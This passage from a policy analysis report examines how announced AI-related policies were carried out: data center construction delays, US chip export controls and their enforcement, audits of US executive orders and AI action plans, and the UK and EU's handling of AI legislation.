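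Equipment orders are a stronger signal. Some transformer parts take three to five years to arrive, and buyers of on-site power systems often pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. A developer that has paid is more likely to intend to build and to have the equipment when it needs it. Securing financing is also a sign of intent, and it makes the developer more able to follow through. In November 2026 Oracle said that it had raised all the money it needed for its current investment cycle, which includes its contract with OpenAI, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). A shortage of money is therefore less likely to cause further delays at Oracle's Stargate sites, but the financing doesn't resolve the pipeline problem in New Mexico.

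Experienced builders allow more time for problems. The developer of the Nebius site, which had not built a data center in the United States before, planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months and took 10 or 11. That was still fast by industry standards, so the main problem was the original schedule. But experienced developers also have delays. QTS, an established developer that publishes the status of its projects, has a pipeline of nearly 5 GW, and about a quarter of it was due to open by the end of 2025 but was still under construction after that. Crusoe, which had little experience, finished its first two buildings faster than any others Cleanview has measured, then fell behind on the next two.

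Political risk is growing, and its effect on a project depends on how far along the project is. On November 19, 2026, after a two-month pause in such approvals, Texas approved a 2.6 GW gas plant for the Shackelford County site. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) notes that an earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing all data center permits until new safeguards were in place. The Shackelford project now has its permit, but developers still applying for one could face a delay that more money or equipment would not shorten.

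## Chip export controls: announcements against rules and shipments

The best data center chips are subject to US export controls. Since 2022, American officials have announced many changes to the rules on which chips may go to China. An announced change can be carried out at one stage, such as a published rule or a license, but not at the next.

### From announcement to shipment

The process usually starts when an official announces what the government will do, but the announcement has no legal effect. To bind all exporters, BIS has to publish a rule in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and other agencies normally review the draft first. BIS also has two faster methods. It can send a letter telling one company that it needs a license for a particular product, as it did in 2022 and 2025 with Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips. It can also issue an interim final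 rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS used a 2018 law to issue its latest chip rule this way, without prior notice.

Most rules require a license instead of banning sales outright. Officials then decide who gets one, for how many chips and on what conditions. The seller still needs a customer, and the customer's government has to let the chips in. After delivery, the conditions have little effect unless BIS can find out where the chips are and who is using them.

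Anyone can read the published rules, but licenses become public mainly when officials testify about them or companies report them. The best public evidence on shipments to China is what Nvidia tells its investors. Nvidia opposes most of the controls, so its complaints about them are less reliable than its sales figures, which it could be sued for misreporting.

### US actions since October 2022

The Biden administration's first big chip rule, in October 2022, aimed to cut China's AI and supercomputing industries off from high-end chips, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains. The table lists the main actions since then. It counts time from the first official notice, not press leaks.

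| Action | First notice | Rule | Time to rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on top AI chips for China | August 2022, letter to Nvidia | October 7, 2022 | About 6 weeks | Tightened a year later |
| Limits extended to slower chips | October 17, 2023 | Same day | None | Largely still in force |
| 140 more companies put on a trade blacklist | December 2, 2024 | Same day | None | No broad reversal |
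| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | January 2025 | Days | Never enforced |
| License required for Nvidia's H20 | April 9, 2025, letter to Nvidia | None by July | – | Reversed after 14 weeks |
| End of the AI Diffusion Rule | May 2025 | November 19, 2026 | 18 months | Mostly rescinded |
| H20 sales allowed | July 14, 2025 | None; licenses from August | – | China held back purchases |
| H200 sales allowed | December 8, 2025 | January 13, 2026 | 5 weeks | Few chips shipped |
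| Permits for AI chips worldwide | February 26, 2026, draft | None | – | Withdrawn after 15 days |
| Licenses for Chinese firms' operations abroad | May 31, 2026 | Guidance only | None | Wider rule in November |
| Remote access, and five more countries | November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | 3 days | In force |

Officials gave almost no public warning of most of the actions that tightened the controls. They had a good reason, since a ban announced months ahead gives buyers time to stockpile. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says that China stockpiled advanced memory chips while Washington was slow to close loopholes. Official statements about new restrictions are therefore nearly always fulfilled but come too late to help forecasters much.

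Plans that officials announced in advance took from five weeks to 18 months. The number of approvals needed can't explain the whole difference, because BIS could have rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule as easily as it wrote the H200 rule. The president had personally promised the H200 sales, and Nvidia could not apply for licenses on the new terms until the rule existed. Nobody was enforcing the Diffusion Rule, however, so leaving it in place seemed to have few consequences.

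According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the 2022 rule relied too heavily on how fast chips can exchange data with one another. Nvidia designed versions with slower connections that it could still sell in China, and BIS restricted those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which BIS restricted after about 17 months. The prediction that BIS would eventually restrict each new chip was right twice, then wrong in July 2025, when the Trump administration reversed the second restriction.

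### What replaced the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule's licensing system would have sorted countries into three tiers, with most in the middle one. When the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, its promise to write a replacement was the vaguest part of the announcement. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that officials had not fully established what the new system would look like.

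The announcement's first effect was apparently unintended. The Diffusion Rule had required licenses for chips sold to Chinese companies operating outside China. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors tougher controls, says Commerce never clarified whether this requirement still applied after the department stopped enforcing the rule. Orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese companies have subsidiaries, then surged. A boom in data center construction there would have raised orders anyway, and nobody knows how many of the chips went to Chinese firms.

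Whether the gap existed in law is also debatable. In its July 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) describes the October 2023 rule as already covering any buyer whose parent company is based in China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) describes Commerce's May 31, 2026 clarification as closing a "potential loophole" that the department had created a year earlier. If companies believed the gap was real, they could have acted on it for a year, even if a court would have found that it didn't exist.

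Commerce's first serious attempt at a replacement would have been nearly as broad as the original. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that officials had drafted rules requiring US permission for virtually all AI chip exports. Foreign operators of very large clusters would also have had to invest in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. The department withdrew the draft a week after Bloomberg's report. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that an official then called any discussions of it preliminary.

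The closest thing to the promised replacement is the rule of November 2026. It adds license requirements for five countries and for data centers that serve Chinese companies, and restores the earlier requirements for countries that were already restricted. It keeps the Diffusion Rule's worldwide reach over some foreign-made chips but has no worldwide tiers. A forecaster who took "replace" in May 2025 to mean a new global system would have been wrong about both the date and the content, though one who predicted only that some new restriction would eventually follow would have been right.

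### The H20 reversal

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. It has much less raw computing power than Nvidia's best chips but plenty of memory, so it is poorly suited to training large models but good at running them. On April 9, 2025, the U.S. government told Nvidia by letter that H20 exports to China needed a license. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase obligations.

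Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump on July 10. Four days later the company announced that the government had assured it of licenses. Officials disagreed about the purpose of the restriction. Some claimed for the first time that it had always been a bargaining chip, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked its removal to Chinese exports of rare earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate a month earlier that there would be no such deal. Because BIS had still not published a rule to back up its April letter, the restriction was easy to drop.

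Rhodium Group suggests separating controls meant to hold back China's chip industry from controls meant for bargaining. It puts restrictions on chipmaking equipment in the first group. The second includes restrictions on chip design software, which Washington imposed and then lifted during the trade talks. The distinction is useful but hard to apply in advance, since officials gave the H20 restriction a new purpose only when they dropped it. The timing of the April letter restricting the H20 was a better clue. It went out on the same day that Trump raised tariffs on China to 125%, which suggested that trade negotiators might later give up the restriction.

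Officials issued the licenses promised in July, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the U.S. government 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales. But Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had not shipped any H20s under those licenses. It also left possible H20 sales to China out of its forecast for the next quarter, even though Huang valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The caution was justified, because Nvidia later reported in a filing that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of the chip and that the company could not sell its H20 inventory.

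The US policy reversal therefore affected China's chip supply much less than the July headlines implied. A forecaster needed to ask separately whether Washington would allow the sales and whether Beijing would.

### H200: a fast rule and slow deliveries

The same thing happened with the H200, a chip almost six times as powerful as the H20. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25%. BIS published the rule 36 days later. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that favors strong controls, explains how the arrangement works.

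The rule caps exports of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. Before export, every chip must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States. Since Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, they have to be imported first, which lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. The Constitution restricts taxes on exports, so the testing requirement may have a legal purpose as well as a technical one. Exporters must also certify that military and blacklisted users won't get access to the chips, and that the sales won't delay American orders.

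CNAS doubted that anyone could honestly certify the last point, because the H200 competes with Nvidia's newer chips for scarce factory capacity and memory. This condition has hardly been tested so far, because few of the chips have reached Chinese customers.

| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Reported Chinese orders, January 2026 | About 2 million |
| Maximum under the US cap, as CNAS estimates it | 850,000 |
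| US licenses by May: about ten companies, up to 75,000 chips each | Up to about 750,000 |
| Purchases that China approved in January for three companies | Over 400,000 |
| Reported deliveries by mid-August | About 20,000 |

The last figure comes from a Financial Times report, cited in The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each. That figure is about 1% of the original orders and less than 3% of the licensed maximum. The Financial Times puts the American limit at 100,000 chips per company, not 75,000, which would make the share of the licensed maximum even smaller.

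Officials' testimony and Nvidia's accounts support a low estimate of H200 shipments to China. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that a Commerce official told Congress in February that Nvidia had not sold any there. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that "very few" had arrived. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) puts the shipments at less than 1% of the quarter's $89 billion in data center revenue, or under $890 million. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be fewer than 30,000 chips, which fits the press reports.

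American policy caused some of the delay. Nvidia says the first licenses, in February, covered small amounts, and the inspection and tariff made the chips slower and more expensive to deliver. The company says it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers. But the main obstacle was in Beijing. Lutnick said so in May, and *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) reports that Nvidia had about 500,000 H200s in stock, mostly for Chinese customers.

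Nvidia's forecasts were a better guide to these sales than either government's announcements. In both August and November, it assumed no revenue from data center chips in China for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Companies have good reasons to forecast cautiously, so Nvidia may have expected some revenue, but the forecasts show that it was not counting on a rush of deliveries after the first chips had gone through.

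### How far officials had signaled the remote access rule

Chinese companies can use American chips without owning them by renting computing time from data centers in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged in May that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

The rule of November 19, 2026 targets this practice by controlling the chips. Suppliers need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. One H200 has about 15,800 units, so around 760 of them would reach the threshold, a tiny fraction of what companies use to train leading models.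 Data centers that already exceed the threshold for such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license now, unless the buyer is an American company.

The rule came out days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore. Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). The idea for the rule was much older than the scandal.

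Rhodium Group wrote in July 2025 that concern about remote access could lead to stricter licensing for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. TweakTown's *US mulls AI chip restrictions for Malaysia and Thailand* described a Commerce draft covering Malaysia and Thailand. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over rented chips, according to Latham & Watkins. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* later reported that a small group was preparing new controls, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said that industry might see a draft as soon as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* then reported that the rule was nearly finished.

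There were also reasons to doubt that a rule was coming. The bill had not become law. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that BIS could already restrict foreign data centers through conditions on chip licenses but had not done so, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an urgent threat. The broader draft had been dropped in March after two weeks of review. Even in August, Nvidia told investors that the scope, timing and requirements of any replacement rule were uncertain.

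By September a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of some remote access rule within a year above 50%, but predicting that it would come in November would have been much harder. The scandal probably affected the timing and perhaps the severity. BIS (2026) unusually stated in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." People who followed only BIS's own statements would not have been following the bodies that wrote the rule.

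The signals were good evidence that the rule would restrict rented chips, but poor evidence of which countries it would affect. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as a mix of changes that people generally expected and others that they did not. Earlier reports had named Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore as likely targets, but not Brazil or Indonesia.

### Enforcement and smuggling

BIS has limited means to enforce these controls. Its fiscal year 2024 budget of about $191 million had to cover export controls on every kind of product. Nvidia's data center business took in that much every five hours in mid-2026. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS report, found that BIS had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

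Licensing has also been slow. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Reuters attributed it to turmoil in the agency's leadership, so more money alone would not have fixed it. The November 2026 rule will add applications from five more countries and from data centers with Chinese customers. Delays may therefore restrict exports more than the rule itself requires.

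A shortage of inspectors has the opposite effect and lets more chips through. Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That median is seven times the number of H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received with American approval by August 2026. Smuggling could easily have supplied more chips than legal H200 sales, but the range is too wide to show that it did.

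*How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, found that sellers were supplying the H200 to Chinese buyers through the gray market before it was legal to sell in China. Companies can also use front firms to obtain chips. According to CNAS, researchers found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably used another company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

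The H200 rule depends on Chinese customers to report who uses their chips, including anyone who connects remotely. CNAS calls this unrealistic because Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also predicts that the license terms will be hard to audit once the chips are in China. Location checks could help detect smuggled chips, but they would not show whether a customer who isn't on the license is using chips that remain in the approved building.

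The new remote access rule has a similar weakness. It exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, but an inspector at a data center can't tell from the hardware whether a rented chip is being used to recommend videos or train a language model. American companies may be quicker to comply than inspectors are to check. The Next Web reports that Nvidia had cut more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers before the rule.

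### China's import limits and draft export controls

The Chinese government rarely publishes its policy on American chips, so outsiders have to infer it from what officials tell companies and customs agents.

By December 2025 the Chinese government had barred state-funded data centers and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Catenaa. In January 2026 customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told companies not to buy them "unless necessary". On January 28 the government was reported to have approved more than 400,000 H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026)). Almost seven months later, two of those companies had about 20,000 H200s between them.

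Reports differ even on where those chips went. Goel writes that China let small batches into the mainland. The Standard, citing the same Financial Times report, says Beijing wants companies to keep the chips outside the mainland. It says Beijing has told companies they can use the chips in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. Engineers on the mainland could still use chips there over a network.

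CNAS compares this approach with China's 2021 limits on fertilizer exports, which officials imposed through customs inspections instead of an explicit ban. Informal limits are easy to adjust and hard for foreigners to challenge. They also kept China's options open before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but MERICS notes that domestic producers cannot yet meet the needs of the largest AI developers. A sincere approval can therefore still come with so many informal conditions that few chips arrive.

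China's long-standing aim of technological self-reliance predicted its actions better than its approval in January did. In July 2025, Rhodium Group cited that aim when it questioned whether Beijing would stay out of companies' decisions about the H20, and it pointed to energy efficiency rules from 2024 that technically barred the chip. But it expected Nvidia to have no trouble finding buyers in the short term. Companies did want the chips, but the government stopped them sooner than Rhodium expected.

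China has begun to use published rules for its own AI exports. On October 16, 2026, the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft would cover companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source releases. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export.

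The draft is still undecided, but it already affects exporters. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A forecaster should treat the adoption of the list and the refusal of an actual export as separate events. A refusal is less likely, given the exemptions, and outsiders may not see it if officials privately discourage a company before it applies.

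### A statement of policy or a constraint

CNAS concluded in January 2026 that the H200 rule was "a statement of current policy, rather than a hard constraint". Officials can change it at any time and can approve exports above the cap. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend of BIS expanding its controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

Both views fit the record, because they apply to different lengths of time. Of the 11 actions in the first table, seven tightened the controls, three loosened them, and one was a proposal to tighten them that Commerce withdrew. But the three that loosened them came one after another between May 2025 and January 2026, so anyone who relied on the long-term trend during those months would have been wrong each time. The government also abandoned two of the seven tightening actions within about four months.

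We also can't tell from the trend which chips China will be able to buy in a few years. Rhodium Group describes a possible "sliding scale", in which Washington allows better American chips as Huawei's improve. The step from the H20 to the H200 fits that idea, and the rules of May and November 2026 don't contradict it, since they deal with Chinese companies' access outside China and leave the H200 policy in place. Under a sliding scale, we would expect the administration to eventually approve a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for China, whereas the long-term trend suggests that it won't.

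A fixed cap on chip sales can become stricter in practice as American computing power grows. CNAS thought China could buy the equivalent of almost 900,000 H200s, counting AMD's chips, which was nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025. CNAS estimates that American computing power has historically about tripled each year. If OpenAI grew at that rate and the cap stayed the same, China's allowance would equal about a third of OpenAI's computing power after one year and a ninth after two.

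## National AI strategies: audits of what was carried out

National AI strategies are harder to check than a promised chip rule, which anyone can confirm by finding one document. The strategies give dozens of tasks to many agencies, and an agency can finish a task on paper without achieving the task's purpose. The United States has the best records because its presidents assign tasks to named agencies, often with deadlines, and researchers have checked the lists item by item.

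### Two orders and a law from 2019 and 2020

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) studied two executive orders from President Trump's first term and one act of Congress. The 2019 order was meant to speed up AI research and set an approach to regulation, and the 2020 order covered the government's own use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 was supposed to give agencies guidance and expertise. All three had the force of law, so they were more binding than most national strategies.

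The researchers divided the three texts into 45 requirements and, in October and November 2022, searched public documents for evidence on each one. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they gave the agencies the benefit of the doubt.

| Mandate | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Could not be confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| 2020 order | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
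| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 7 (16%) | 26 (58%) |

These counts are reconstructed from the paper's percentages because the paper is inconsistent. Its text gives 11 implemented requirements, which would be 24% instead of the stated 27%. Its summary table also appears to have the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings swapped. According to the text, agencies met none of the act's four requirements with deadlines, which matches the table only if the headings are switched.

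The government fulfilled 27% of the requirements if the unconfirmed ones count as failures, and 63% if they are left out. Both rates are low, since the instructions were binding and came from the government itself.

Agencies were more likely to carry out a requirement in the two orders if it named a specific product and a date, but many of the products were late. A report on cloud computing for AI research and the White House budget office's guidance on regulating AI each came out about 16 months late.

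Setting deadlines did not ensure that the act was carried out. The government's personnel office was supposed to plan a new job category for AI specialists by May 2021 and create it by July 2022. The budget office was due to give agencies a memo on buying and using AI by October 2021, and the agencies were to publish plans consistent with it six months later. The memo did not appear, so the agencies had no guidance to follow in their plans, and an audit can show this kind of missed deadline as several failures.

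Lawrence and colleagues also looked at two disclosures that many agencies had to make. The first was a plan describing each agency's powers to regulate AI. Only five of 41 agencies (12%) had published one by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. The five that count as having complied include the Department of Energy, which wrote "None" in every section, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

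The second disclosure was an inventory of how the agency used AI, and the result depends on which agencies are counted.

| Agencies counted | Number | Published an inventory | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies and sub-agencies | 220 | 52 | 76% |
| Parent agencies only | 78 | 17 | 78% |
| Those with over 400 employees, including sub-agencies | 125 | 47 | 62% |
| Parent agencies with over 400 employees | 37 | 16 | 57% |

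The order did not say whether an agency that used no AI had to report that, so some of the missing inventories may not have been failures to comply. But even in the most favorable group the researchers examined, at least 47% of agencies had published no inventory. The housing department published an inventory that listed no uses of AI, although an earlier study had found some.

The researchers blame a shortage of staff, expertise and committed leaders, made worse by vague instructions. Nobody had published a list of the agencies required to produce a regulatory plan. The researchers asked for a list, received no answer and drew up their own. Some of the 36 agencies that published no plan may not have known that the order applied to them.

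### The 2023 order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much larger. *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), counts 150 requirements in it. HAI found that the order defined tasks, responsibilities and timelines much more clearly than the earlier orders had.

| Checkpoint | Requirements due that the White House said were complete | Confirmed by Stanford |
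|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52%) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71%) |

These percentages measure the share of the White House's completion claims that outsiders could confirm. They are not fulfillment rates, because they leave out requirements that were due but that the White House had not reported as finished. At 90 days, Stanford HAI found progress on eight of the ten requirements it could not fully confirm, which suggests that the White House often reported work as finished too early but seldom made it up. Some of the unconfirmed work may also have been finished without being made public.

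The agencies carrying out the AI executive order were short of money from the start. Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) reported complaints that the White House and Congress had for years neglected NIST, the standards agency responsible for much of the technical work. Agencies had permission to hire AI experts but struggled to attract them from Silicon Valley. NIST still completed many of its tasks, since a small team can write guidance. The order's first year therefore provides little evidence of how agencies would have handled tasks that needed large budgets.

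Stanford HAI last updated the status of the requirements in June 2024. Trump repealed the order on January 20, 2025, and Stanford closed the tracker without a final count. A forecaster who expected the remaining tasks to proceed at the pace of the first 180 days would have had to adjust for the chance that Biden's party would lose the election.

### The AI Action Plan of 2025

Three days after the repeal, Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. They published it in July 2025, within days of the deadline. The Wilson Center, a think tank, divided the plan into 103 recommendations in *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) and looked for public evidence on each up to August 27, 2026. It judged seven completed, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress, and could not verify the other 33. News coverage usually counts "more than 90" policy actions in the plan, as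 GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* does.

| Treatment of the 33 unverifiable recommendations | Completed ones only | Partly implemented ones count too |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as not done | 7 of 103 (7%) | 61 of 103 (59%) |
| Left out | 7 of 70 (10%) | 61 of 70 (87%) |

Within 13 months, the administration had acted on most of the plan and completed 7% of it. A forecaster can learn more from which tasks progressed than from these totals. The Wilson Center found that departments did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and less well on those that depended on construction, money from Congress, or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

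| Area | What agencies had produced | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Data center permits | Two projects in a fast-track program | Evidence that permits take less time |
| Federal land | Four sites chosen in the first round | Completed data centers |
| Electricity | About $1.9 billion offered for grid upgrades | New transmission capacity |
| AI exports | A program with 78 applications | Named export packages and financing |
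| Government purchasing | Agreements that give agencies access to AI tools | Evidence of better purchasing |
| Financial market for computing power | Nothing found | The market itself |

Thirteen months is too short to build a power line, so it is too early to count the grid recommendations as failures. But the standard for "completed" is also lenient, because an agency only had to produce the public document or program the plan called for, whether or not it had any effect.

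Some of the progress would probably have happened without the plan. The Department of Energy identified 16 possible federal sites for data centers in April 2025, three months before the plan came out. A program that gives researchers free access to computing power has reached more than 600 teams, but began as a pilot under Biden. Officials were already working on these recommendations, so forecasters learned little from seeing them in the plan.

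The plan was also an incomplete guide to what the administration would do. By July 2026, the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities in AI had departed from the plan, according to *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026). A count of completed recommendations would not show this, because an audit of a plan covers only what the plan mentions.

### Britain's 38 out of 50

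In January 2025, the UK government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which made 50 recommendations by Matt Clifford, a technology investor. Prime Minister Keir Starmer endorsed the plan and promised to take the recommendations forward. The government reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) that it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions.

That is more than ten times the Wilson Center's completion rate for the American plan, but the comparison is unfair to the Americans because the British government graded itself. According to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*, the figure comes from a dashboard that the prime minister's own data team built. The government also defined its commitments when it responded to the plan, and it can be much easier to meet a commitment to begin something than to achieve the recommendation's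 aim.

The law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) accepted the total but found that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. One unfinished item was a "sandbox", a scheme that lets companies test AI products under supervision where current rules would hinder them. The government had only asked for evidence on how to design it.

The progress report contains some solid results. Hospitals were using AI on a third of National Health Service chest X-rays, about 2.4 million scans, with money from a dedicated fund. The Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol began operating in July 2025, but the previous government had announced it in 2023, so little of the credit belongs to the plan.

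Other items are only first steps. The government had designated five "AI Growth Zones", where data centers are supposed to get planning permission and power faster, but the report lists moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as work still to do. The government had also delivered a million AI courses toward a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. One worker can take several courses, so the number of people trained may be much lower than a million.

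The UK government's infographic on the plan (2026) reports that computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.) The target for 2030 is 420 exaflops. Even after a tenfold rise in a year, Britain started 2026 with 5% of that target, and capacity would have to grow by about 82% a year for five years to reach it.

The same document says that companies had pledged £68 billion of investment since January 2025. In March 2026, Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) described a Guardian investigation that found "phantom investments" among such pledges, including money that may not have been new and jobs that nobody could account for. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British company Nscale announced one well-known project, Stargate UK, in September 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship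 UK AI project* (2026) reports that the partners paused it in April 2026. The Guardian had found a scaffolding yard and no sign of construction on the site meant for the project's supercomputer. A government can therefore report a pledge accurately even if the investment never happens.

### The British AI bill

Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful AI models in its 2024 election manifesto (Harbottle & Lewis, *The King's Speech and the AI Bill*). It won a large majority that July. The promise was softer two weeks later in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws. The king said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Euronews, 2024), but he did not name a bill.

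In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, delayed the promised legislation to regulate companies developing the most powerful AI models by at least a year. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that ministers wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026) found that AI legislation was "conspicuously absent" from the next King's Speech, on May 13, 2026. The government had instead decided to put AI measures into bills on other subjects, according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). One measure would let businesses test new products, including AI, in sandboxes, and another would create a legal framework for police use of facial recognition.

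Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. That autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this overstated. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners, which is different from being forbidden to train.

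On October 12, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, explains that this meant considering whether to add protections to an existing cybersecurity bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. These protections could become law, but they would protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, which is much narrower than regulating the developers of powerful models.

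Burnham's tone became more urgent in November, after a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry that he said AI had assisted. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI accord while Britain leads the group in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents human control of AI as the core principle. But Khan's *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) noted that the government still had not committed to any new laws. On December 7 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that no one country could pass an AI law, and that a British one could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026).

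Institutional friction is a poor explanation for these two and a half years. The government had the votes to pass a bill but never introduced one, and its reasons kept changing. In 2025 ministers said they wanted a bigger bill, in October 2026 they said they saw no need for one, and by December they said such a law was beyond the power of any single country. An organization held up by a particular obstacle usually keeps citing it. The simplest explanation is that ministers stopped believing regulation was worth the risk to investment and access well before they said so.

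A forecaster could have noticed the change from the government's wording. It first promised "binding regulation", then said it would "seek" legislation, then promised a later and larger bill, and then a set of principles. Each statement committed the government to less than the one before, even as ministers' warnings about AI became stronger.

### The EU's delayed law

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, with its rules set to apply in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked to postpone the largest part of the Act, and EU lawmakers later agreed to new dates.

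| Rules | Original date | Date after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

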